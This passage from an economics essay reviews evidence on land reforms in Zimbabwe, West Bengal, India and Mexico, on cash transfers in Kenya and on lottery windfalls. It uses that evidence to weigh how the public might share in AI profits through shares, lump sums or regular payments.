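- Violence drove out experienced farmers, sometimes in the middle of a season, and irrigation equipment was stolen or fell into disrepair.
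- Commercial farmers had borrowed against their title deeds. The state cancelled those deeds and gave most settlers only permits, which banks would not accept as security for a loan.
- Many settlers knew how to farm a small plot but not how to run an irrigated estate, and some larger farms went to officials with other jobs.
- Severe drought struck in 2001–02 and returned several times in the following years.
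- The government held down crop prices and printed money, which led to hyperinflation by 2008 and left farmers without fertiliser or fuel.

Economists disagree about how much each cause mattered. Craig Richardson compared rainfall with economic growth over several decades and concluded in 2007 that drought explained little of the collapse, which he blamed mainly on lost property rights. Jens Andersson objected that smallholders on communal land grew most of the country's maize. They had never held title deeds, so cancelling deeds could not directly explain why their harvests fell too. Shortages of fertiliser and credit could have hurt both the smallholders and the farmers who lost their deeds.

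Later evidence makes it doubtful that small farms themselves were the problem. Ian Scoones and colleagues followed 400 settler households in Masvingo province and found in 2010 that many were investing in their farms and producing a surplus, although others were struggling or had left. About two thirds of the beneficiaries there were ordinary rural or urban people rather than political insiders. Masvingo is dry and had little of the intensive farming that other regions lost, so the results may not apply to the whole country.

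In 2023 farmers sold almost 300 million kg of tobacco, more than before the seizures, and smallholders grew most of it. Tobacco companies had begun lending them seed and fertiliser and taking repayment out of the crop, so the farmers did not need a title deed to borrow. The recovery suggests that lack of credit had held production back more than farm size or lack of skill. This kind of lending worked less well for crops that farmers could easily sell elsewhere without repaying the lender.

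Zimbabwe seized the farms, but in 2020 it still agreed to pay the former owners $3.5 billion in compensation for buildings and other improvements. It has paid only a small part of this so far.

### Why a larger share of the crop can raise the harvest

West Bengal's tenants were mostly sharecroppers, who paid their landlords a fraction of the harvest instead of a fixed rent. Sharecropping weakens the incentive to work, because a tenant who keeps half the crop puts in all the effort to grow another 100 kg of rice but receives only 50 kg.

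Banerjee, Gertler and Ghatak (2002), in *Empowerment and Efficiency*, explain why landlords accept a share of the crop. A fixed rent would give the tenant the best incentive, but a poor tenant cannot pay it after a bad harvest. The landlord therefore takes more when the crop is good and less when it fails.

A simplified version of their model shows how the share affects the harvest. If the tenant works hard enough to grow x kg, the effort is as unpleasant as losing x²/2,000 kg of rice, so each extra kilogram is harder to produce than the one before. A tenant who keeps a fraction s of the crop chooses the x that makes

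**s × x − x²/2,000**

as large as possible, which is x = 1,000 × s.

| Share the tenant keeps | Harvest | Landlord receives | Tenant's gain after effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 500 kg | 250 kg | 125 kg |
| 75% | 750 kg | 188 kg | 281 kg |
| 100%, as owner | 1,000 kg | nothing | 500 kg |

A landlord free to set the terms would choose a share of 50%, because that brings in the most, 250 kg. If the law raises the tenant's share to 75%, the landlord's fraction of the crop halves, but the harvest grows, so the landlord's income falls by only a quarter and the tenant gains more than the landlord loses.

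The effect of secure tenure on output is harder to predict from theory alone. Tenants have more reason to dig a well or improve the soil when the landlord cannot take the field away. But some landlords had used the threat of eviction to make tenants work harder, and secure tenure removes that threat.

### How much Operation Barga changed

West Bengal had protected sharecroppers in law since the 1950s, but landlords used loopholes and intimidation to prevent tenants from registering. A left-wing coalition won power in 1977, closed most of the loopholes and started Operation Barga, in which officials went from village to village to register tenants. Registered tenants could stay for life and pass the tenancy on to their children, as long as they farmed the land and paid the landlord's legal share. That share was at most 25% of the crop, or 50% if the landlord paid for seed, fertiliser and everything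 else except labour. Registration rose from about 15% of sharecroppers to 65% by 1993.

Banerjee and colleagues surveyed 480 sharecroppers in 48 villages. Of these, 80% said that landlords in their village had threatened tenants with eviction before the reform, and 96% said that evicting a registered tenant was difficult or impossible afterwards. The proportion of tenants who kept more than half of the crop rose from 17% to 39%, so most still kept half or less, although the law allowed them 75%. Some tenants depended on their landlords for loans and did not want to upset them.

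The reform also caused some land to change owners. Landlords who expected less rent and could no longer remove their tenants often sold their land, sometimes to the tenants. Others gave a tenant part of the land if the tenant gave up any claim to the rest. Because the price of land depends on the income its owner can expect, protecting the tenants' income also made the land cheaper for them to buy.

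To measure the effect on harvests, Banerjee and colleagues first compared West Bengal with neighbouring Bangladesh, which has a similar climate and farming but did not reform tenancy. Rice yields had grown at almost the same rate in both places between 1969 and 1978. From 1979 to 1993 they grew by 69% in West Bengal and 44% in Bangladesh. After adjusting for rainfall, irrigation and new rice varieties, Banerjee and colleagues estimated that by 1988–91 the reform had raised West Bengal's yields by 18%.

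They then compared 14 West Bengal districts and found that yields rose faster where more sharecroppers had registered. This implied that Operation Barga raised the state's rice yields by about 20%, which was 28% of the yield growth in that period. They estimated that sharecroppers farmed only a quarter of the rice land, so yields on that land would have had to rise by about 62%, with an uncertainty range of 15% to 105%.

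### Why critics think the effect was smaller

Bardhan and Mookherjee (2007), in *Land Reform and Farm Productivity in West Bengal*, doubted that the reform covered enough land to have such a large effect. In the 89 villages they studied, registered tenants farmed about 6% of the land. For that land alone to raise average yields by 20%, its own yields would have had to more than quadruple. Banerjee and colleagues used a larger figure, a quarter, because unregistered tenants also got better terms and some sharecroppers bought their land.

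Bardhan and Mookherjee used surveys of individual farms instead of official district averages, whose reliability critics had questioned. They also had records of what each village council supplied to farmers. They estimated that Operation Barga raised average yields by about 5%. Tenant farms gained between 8% and 20%, but that estimate was imprecise. Much of the total effect came from farms without tenants. Those farms may have gained because village councils served small farmers better once landlords lost some of their power, or because neighbours copied successful methods.

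Cheap credit, irrigation and free kits of seed and fertiliser had larger effects than registration. A later study, *Subsidized Farm Input Programs and Agricultural Performance*, found that the kits accounted for almost two thirds of the growth in farm output per acre from 1982 to 1995.

Kurosaki, Parinduri and Paul (2016), in *Evaluating Efficiency Gains from Tenancy Reform Targeting a Heterogeneous Group of Sharecroppers*, found a negligible effect. They compared each West Bengal district with a weighted mix of districts from other Indian states that had resembled it before 1977, a method similar to the one Jones and Marinescu used for Alaska. The other states had carried out land reforms of their own, which complicates the comparison.

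The studies with more detailed data and closer matching point to an effect on output between zero and about 5%, and the original estimate of 20% now looks too high. Tenants kept more of the crop and could no longer be evicted at will, and none of these studies found that output fell.

Some drawbacks may have appeared later. Registered tenants could not sublet their land, even to a neighbour who would have farmed it better. *Does Sharecropping Affect Productivity and Long-Term Investment*, a survey of 200 villages, estimates the loss from these arrangements at 25% or more of potential efficiency. Tenancies that suited farmers in 1980 could also pass to grandchildren who worked in Calcutta and had little interest in growing rice.

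### Which Indian reforms reduced poverty

Indian states passed four kinds of land law, which regulated tenancy, abolished the rent-collecting intermediaries between farmers and the state, limited how much land one owner could hold, and combined scattered plots into single farms. In *Land Reform, Poverty Reduction, and Growth* (2000), Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess counted these laws in 16 states from 1958 to 1992 and compared the totals with later poverty rates. Poverty fell more in states that had regulated tenancy or abolished intermediaries. Limiting landholdings and merging plots had no clear effect on poverty.

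Indian landowners evaded the limits on land ownership by registering fields in relatives' names, and most states transferred very little land. Besley and Burgess therefore compared tenancy laws with redistribution that hardly took place. Their results cannot show whether protecting income helps the poor more than transferring land does, or what a reform like Taiwan's would have done for India's poor.

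Rural 21's *Land reform and agricultural productivity in India* (2008) reports that land reform lowered farm productivity in India overall, mainly because of limits on land ownership, but raised it in West Bengal, which enforced its laws rigorously. Poverty can fall even when output falls. If a harvest shrinks from 100 sacks to 95 but the tenants' share rises from 50% to 60%, they receive 57 sacks instead of 50.

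Tenancy laws also harmed some of the people they were meant to help. *The Regulation of Land Markets* (Besley, Leight and colleagues, 2011) found that, about 30 years after most of India's reforms, areas with stricter tenancy rules had less unequal landholdings and higher farm wages. But landowners there had become less willing to rent out land and had sold it mostly to middle-caste tenants who could afford it. Low-caste families without access to credit were more likely to end up landless. A protected share of income benefits people who already have a contract, but it can make owners reluctant to offer new ones.

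### Mexican land that farmers could not leave

Between 1914 and 1992 Mexico broke up large estates and gave the land to communities called *ejidos*, whose members each farmed a plot. Members owned the crops they grew but could not sell the land, rent it out, or hire workers to farm it. A member who left a plot unused for two years could lose it to the next person on a waiting list.

These rules kept families on farms even when they could have earned more by renting out their land and working elsewhere. Suppose a family earns 100 pesos a day from its plot and could earn 80 in town, while a neighbour would pay 40 a day to rent the land. Under the old rules the family stays, because moving would mean giving up the plot. If it can rent the land out, it moves and receives 120. The neighbour also benefits, since they chose to rent at that price.

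From 1993 to 2006 the Mexican government gave more than 3.6 million families certificates for their plots. Holders could stop farming without losing the land and could rent or sell it within the community. *Delinking Land Rights from Land Use* (de Janvry, Emerick and colleagues, 2015) compared communities that received certificates early with those that received them later. Migration had followed similar trends in both groups before the programme.

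Families with certificates became 28% more likely to have a member who had moved away. Certification reduced the communities' population by about 4% and accounted for about 70,000 departures between 1990 and 2000, a fifth of the people these communities lost. Yet the cultivated area hardly changed, because the remaining farmers took over the land, increasing the size of the average farm by 5% to 10%. Households also spent more on things other than food, which suggests they were better off.

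The certificates might instead have helped people migrate by giving them something to sell to pay for the journey. De Janvry and colleagues tested this using a separate programme that had given cash to families in randomly chosen villages. If a lack of money had kept people at home, certificates should have made less difference in villages that had already received cash, but the researchers found no sign of this.

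A ban on selling AI shares would be much less restrictive than Mexico's ejido rules. People whose shares are locked in an account cannot turn them into cash, but they can move to another city or change jobs and still receive the dividends. A payment that depends on where people live, such as Alaska's dividend, comes closer to the ejido rules because people who move away for good lose it.

### Where farmland and AI differ

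A 10-hectare farm can be divided into ten small farms, each run by the family that owns it. Dividing a $10 billion data centre among 340 million people would give each of them about $29 worth of equipment, perhaps a fraction of one chip, and the chips are useful mainly because they share power, cooling and fast connections. It is more practical to keep the equipment together and give people shares in the data centre. Taiwan took a similar approach in 1953, when it divided fields among tenants but kept its factories whole and gave landlords shares in them.

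An AI model differs from both farmland and data centres because anyone who has the file can copy it. A government could in principle give every household its own copy, but people would still need computers powerful enough to run it. They could earn little by renting it out, because everyone else would have the same model. Distributing copies would spread the use of AI but eliminate most of the income that owners now receive from keeping the model to themselves.

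Sharecropping reforms can raise output because the person who receives the larger share also does the work. Most citizens who received a share of AI profit would have no influence on how much a data centre produced. Investors, managers and engineers make the decisions that affect output, and a larger public share leaves them with less. They are in the tenant's position in the sharecropping table, and the public is in the landlord's. West Bengal's rule for landlords who paid for seed and fertiliser suggests a way to limit the harm to their incentives. A state that wants a large share of the profit can pay the same share of the costs, as it would under the cash-flow tax described earlier.

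Land also lasts longer than AI chips. Taiwanese families could still grow rice in the 1980s on fields they had bought in 1953, while chips that lose 30% of their value each year are worth only 17% of their original price after five years. People who were given chips would soon have to buy new ones. Shares in a company include a claim on the equipment it buys later, but only if it keeps some of its profit to buy that equipment.

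## Lump sums and regular payments: the Kenya trial and lottery winners

Mexico's old land rules gave a family the income from its plot but no way to turn the plot into money. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly has paid some villagers a single sum and others a monthly income, so economists can measure how much the form of a payment matters. Lotteries in Georgia, Sweden and Florida provide evidence on larger windfalls, because the recipients were chosen at random.

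### Four groups of villages

*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that randomly divided 295 villages in two poor rural counties into four groups. GiveDirectly paid each adult separately, so a woman who left her husband kept her payments.

- In 44 villages, every adult receives $0.75 a day, or about $23 a month, for 12 years.
- In 80 villages, every adult received the same monthly payment for only two years.
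- In 71 villages, every adult received about $500 at the start. GiveDirectly split it into two halves, two months apart, to stay within the limits on mobile phone transfers.
- In 100 villages, nobody received anything.

Discounted at 8% a year, the two-year payments were worth about $500, the same as the lump sum. The 12-year payments were worth about $2,140.

Payments began in the first half of 2018, and the main surveys took place between October 2019 and January 2020. By then, adults in all three paid groups had received almost the same amount. Differences between the two monthly groups must therefore come mainly from what people expected to receive later. Differences between the lump-sum group and the two-year group must come mainly from when the money arrived.

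Two of the five economists, Michael Faye and Paul Niehaus, are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly. The team registered its main outcomes in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable ones later.

### What people did with the money

The table compares each paid group with the villages that received nothing. Asterisks mark estimates that chance could easily explain.

| | 12-year income | Two-year income | Lump sum |
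| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of businesses, including farms | +14% | +5%* | +20% |
| Business revenue minus costs | +52% | +27% | +65% |
| Household earnings, without the payments | +20%* | +27% | +51% |
| Household consumption | +5%* | +8% | +7% |
| Household savings | +29% | +34% | +32% |
| Hours worked | +2%* | +4%* | +3%* |
| People with signs of depression (47% without payments) | −8 points | −7 points | −4 points |

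The lump sum clearly created more businesses than the two-year income, which cost the same. Its lead in net revenue is less certain. The lump sum and the 12-year income had similar effects on businesses, and most of the growth came from small shops.

The earnings figures are rough. Households that received no payments reported consuming about three times as much as they earned, so they probably understated their earnings.

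No group worked less. In the 12-year villages, the average household worked about 100 fewer hours a year for wages and about 100 more in its own non-farm business. Jones and Marinescu also found no fall in employment from Alaska's dividend.

Households also kept part of the money. Adjusted for local prices, they had received about $3,000 each and held $580 to $1,150 more in goods, business assets and savings than households without payments. They thought their land had gained more value than that, but few people there buy or sell land, so nobody can check their estimates against market prices.

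Each form of payment did better on some outcomes. More children scored above 250 on the primary school exam in the lump-sum villages, while only the two-year income improved children's weight and height. The lump sum reduced depression the least. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who had invested their money worried because they would get no more if their business failed.

### Why a small business needs a large sum

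Suppose a market stall costs $200 and a villager can save $10 from each monthly payment of $23. Saving enough takes 20 months. Someone who receives payments for two years then has only four left for stock and repairs, so the stall may not seem worth the sacrifice. Someone who receives them for 12 years has 124 left. Someone who receives a $500 lump sum can open the stall immediately and have $300 left for stock.

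Banerjee and colleagues use a model with the same logic. Each month a household divides its money between spending and saving, and

**wealth next month = R × (wealth now − spending + income)**

Nobody will lend to the household, so its wealth cannot fall below zero. R is below 1 at first, because people without a safe savings account lose part of what they save. R rises above 1 if the household pays the fixed cost of starting a business.

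They simulated a household with $1,432 of wealth that receives $131 a month for two years, $131 a month for 12 years, or $3,000 at once, again adjusted for local prices. If a business costs $2,900, the lump-sum household starts one immediately, the 12-year household starts one after saving for a while, and the two-year household never starts one. If the business costs $1,450, all three start one immediately, and if the payments double, all three can afford the $2,900 business. The lump sum therefore has an advantage only when a good project costs more than people can easily save.

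The results support two parts of this explanation: that people could not borrow freely, and that a business needed a minimum size to start. The lump sum and the two-year income had the same present value, so they would have had the same effect if people could borrow freely. If a business could start at any size, the two-year group would have opened as many businesses as the lump-sum group, but smaller ones.

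Other factors may have encouraged investment in the 12-year villages. A shopkeeper there could expect neighbours to have money for another decade, and a guaranteed income makes a failed business less dangerous. The trial cannot separate these effects from the effect of having longer to save.

GiveDirectly has since started paying about $700 each to as many as 230,000 adults in Malawi. *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026) reports that people in one village bought the area's first refrigerator and now sell chilled water. A refrigerator is a typical lumpy purchase because it can't be bought in parts.

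### How savings clubs turned an income into a sum

Many Kenyans without bank accounts belong to rotating savings clubs. *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (Aizenman, 2023) describes one near Lake Victoria whose members each put in $10 a month and took turns receiving the whole $100.

A villager who saves $10 a month alone needs ten months to collect $100. If ten villagers form a club, each put in $10 a month and take turns collecting the $100, the first gets it after one month and the last after ten, so the average wait is five and a half months. The early recipients in effect borrow from the later ones without interest.

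Households in the 12-year villages paid 70% more into clubs than households that received no money. The increase was 16% in the lump-sum villages and 8% in the two-year villages. Tavneet Suri, one of the economists, told Aizenman that the long promise may have made members trust each other. Someone who receives the $100 first has to keep paying for nine more months, and the others can more easily count on that if everyone in the village has a guaranteed income.

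The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the promise. The economists' questions about the clubs, asked in autumn 2022, covered the previous three years. The two-year payments had ended by mid-2020, so for most of that time only the 12-year group still had monthly payments to put into a club.

Households in the 12-year villages borrowed no more through ordinary loans than households that received no payments, although they could expect $23 per adult every month until 2030.

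### What happened after the first two years

The pandemic hit the new businesses soon after the main survey. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*, found that recipients were modestly less hungry, sick and depressed than people without payments, but had lost the extra income from their new businesses. Niehaus and Suri (2024), in *Cash Transfers*, add that households with the long-term income went hungry less but lost more business revenue, because more of them had started businesses.

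Nobody has yet reported whether the lump-sum villages kept their lead after that. Evidence from other programmes is mixed:

- In a separate Kenyan programme, families who received about $1,000 were spending roughly 12% more than similar families up to seven years later, according to GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026). The charity ran that programme itself, and the researchers have not published these results.
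- In Uganda, young people who received about $375 each earned more for four years, but the others had largely caught up by the ninth. In the twelfth year, during the pandemic, male recipients were earning 22% more than men who had received nothing.

A lump sum can also meet basic needs. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) found that one-time payments of $1,000 to poor Kenyan households reduced infant deaths by 48%. But *Cash Transfer Timing* (2024) reports that programmes lasting more than two years tend to do more for children's health, nutrition and education. This may be because longer programmes pay more in total, a problem the Kenyan trial avoided by comparing equal amounts.

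### Georgia's land lottery of 1832

In 1832 the state of Georgia held a lottery for land it was taking from the Cherokee, whom the US Army forced out six years later. Nearly every adult white man in the state took part. About one in five won a plot of 160 acres, which he could sell immediately.

For *Up from Poverty?* (2013), the economists Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie looked up lottery winners and losers in the 1850 census. The wealth they measured was mostly land and enslaved people. Eighteen years after the lottery, winners were still richer on average, by nearly the median man's total wealth. But very poor men were about as common among winners as among losers. The prize had mainly moved men from the middle of the wealth distribution to the top.

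Their later paper, *Shocking Behavior* (2016), followed the winners' families for about 50 years. Winners had slightly more children than losers but did not send them to school at higher rates. Their sons grew up no richer and no more literate than losers' sons, and their grandchildren were no more likely to attend school.

These results are a reason not to expect one grant to end poverty across generations. The average winner was still well ahead in 1850, so the results do not show that winners wasted their prizes. Land on the Georgia frontier was also fairly cheap, so a lack of money to buy it may have held back fewer families there than in Kenya.

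### Swedish winners' work and health

Sweden's detailed tax and health records let researchers follow lottery players for years. David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues compared players who had the same chance of a prize but won different amounts.

*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017) found that lottery winners' yearly earnings before tax fell by about 1.1% of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 earned about $1,100 less each year. Most winners kept working. The drop began immediately and lasted for at least a decade, so over ten years winners earned less by a total of about 11% of the prize.

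One of the lotteries paid some winners monthly for 10 to 50 years. The main estimate pools these prizes, converted to their present value, with the lump sums, so it can't be used to tell whether monthly payments or lump sums reduce work more.

*Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (2016), by some of the same researchers, found no sign that winning the lottery made adults live longer or use less hospital care, though winners may have taken slightly fewer drugs for mental illness. Rich Swedes live longer than poor ones, but the study ruled out an effect of prizes on lifespan even one-sixth as large as this gap would suggest. Winners' children did about as well at school as other children.

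The Swedish results differ sharply from the fall in infant deaths in Kenya, but the two are compatible. Swedes already have public health care and free schools, so a prize gives them little that would keep them or their children alive. Most people in a rich country with a good safety net would probably also use a payment from an AI fund for less vital things.

### Whether winners usually lose everything

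A popular claim is that 70% of lottery winners go bankrupt within a few years. News reports often attributed it to the National Endowment for Financial Education, an American non-profit, which said in 2018 that none of its research supported the figure.

In *The Ticket to Easy Street?* (2011), Scott Hankins, Mark Hoekstra and Paige Marta Skiba matched about 35,000 winners of Florida's Fantasy 5 lottery game with court records. Roughly 1,900 of the winners, or 5.4%, filed for bankruptcy within five years.

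The economists also compared people who won $50,000 to $150,000 with people who won less than $10,000. Winners of the larger prizes were about half as likely to file for bankruptcy in the first two years, but more likely to file in the next three. After five years, about the same share of each group had filed, so the larger prizes had delayed bankruptcies without preventing them.

This is discouraging evidence about lump sums for people in financial trouble. The typical large prize was about $65,000, more than the roughly $49,000 in unsecured debt that bankrupt winners typically had. Yet winners of large prizes who filed for bankruptcy had about as few assets and as much debt as winners of small prizes who filed, which suggests that little of the prize was left. But about 95% of winners never filed during those five years, and the study does not show what they did with their money.

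Swedish lottery winners seem to have kept much of their gains. For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Cesarini surveyed players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives and their finances, and the difference did not fade with time.

### When a monthly payment protects people from themselves

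Some people do spend a windfall faster than they would like, and a simple calculation shows how. Suppose someone has $12,000 to last a year. Their satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their monthly spending, and each month they care only half as much about any later month as about the present one. With n months left, including the current one, they spend

**fraction of remaining money = 1/(1 + (n − 1)/2)**

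They spend $1,846 in the first month, intending to be careful afterwards. But the second month becomes the present, and they overspend again. In the last month they have $154.

If the same person receives $1,000 a month and cannot borrow, they spend $1,000 a month. If a lender will advance the remaining payments, they again spend $1,846 in the first month and, after interest, less than $154 in the last. Being unable to borrow therefore protects this person from running out of money, even though it keeps a Kenyan villager from opening a stall.

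The Florida bankruptcies fit this pattern, though illness or gifts to relatives could also explain some of them. The Swedish and Kenyan results suggest that the pattern is not typical. Niehaus and Suri report that families in an earlier GiveDirectly programme overwhelmingly preferred large, infrequent payments when they could choose how to receive their money. People who worry about their own self-control may also want a lump sum if they can immediately turn it into something hard to spend, such as a roof. A ban on selling granted shares imposes the same protection on everyone.

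### Turning one form into the other

People can turn an income into a lump sum only if someone will lend against it. The table shows how much a Kenyan adult could raise by pledging all 12 years of payments to a lender.

| Yearly interest rate | Cash the adult could raise |
| --- | --- |
| 8% | $2,140 |
| 20% | $1,320 |
| 60% | $570 |
| No lender will accept the promise | nothing |

At 60%, borrowing against a promise worth four times the lump sum would raise only slightly more cash than the lump sum. In the last row, the adult can't borrow and has to save up or join a club. A law that forbids borrowing against a basic income would put everyone in that position, at least for that income.

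Turning a lump sum into an income requires a safe place to keep it. At 8% a year, $500 would provide $5.34 a month for 12 years, but kept at home as cash it would provide only $3.47, even if nobody stole it and prices did not rise. Recipients can also outlive their money. A 65-year-old who keeps $200,000 in cash and spends $10,000 a year runs out at 85. An insurer can promise an income for life because the money left by customers who die early helps pay those who live to 100. A state that pays everyone a monthly income provides the same protection without a private contract.

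### If wages fall and capital earns more

High returns to capital do not necessarily favour lump sums, even though people could invest the money at once. The new businesses in Kenya also depended on their owners' work. If AI can do that work more cheaply, a shop or repair business may earn little even while data centres earn a great deal.

People could buy shares instead, but shares do not have the fixed cost that gave the lump sum its advantage, since anyone with access to an index fund can invest $23 a month. A public fund can also earn the same return for citizens, so those without a lump sum lose out only if the fund invests badly or does not raise its payments as it grows.

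Low wages would also make it harder to recover from a mistake. A worker who loses $50,000 and can save $5,000 a year needs ten years to replace it, while someone without a wage may never do so. A regular income would then be worth more as protection than it was to the Swedish winners, most of whom still had jobs.

A lump sum would be most useful earlier, while retraining or moving to another city can still lead to a well-paid job. A laid-off worker who receives $1,029 a year, the most the Sanders bill's sponsor expects it to pay, would need almost 15 years of payments to cover a $15,000 retraining course. Banks might not lend the money to someone without a job.

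The government could partly solve this by lending against its own payments. At 4% interest, borrowing against ten yearly payments of $1,029 would give the worker about $8,300 at once, but nothing more from the fund for a decade. Limiting the loan to three years of payments would provide about $2,900, enough for a move or a shorter course, and the yearly payments would resume in the fourth year.
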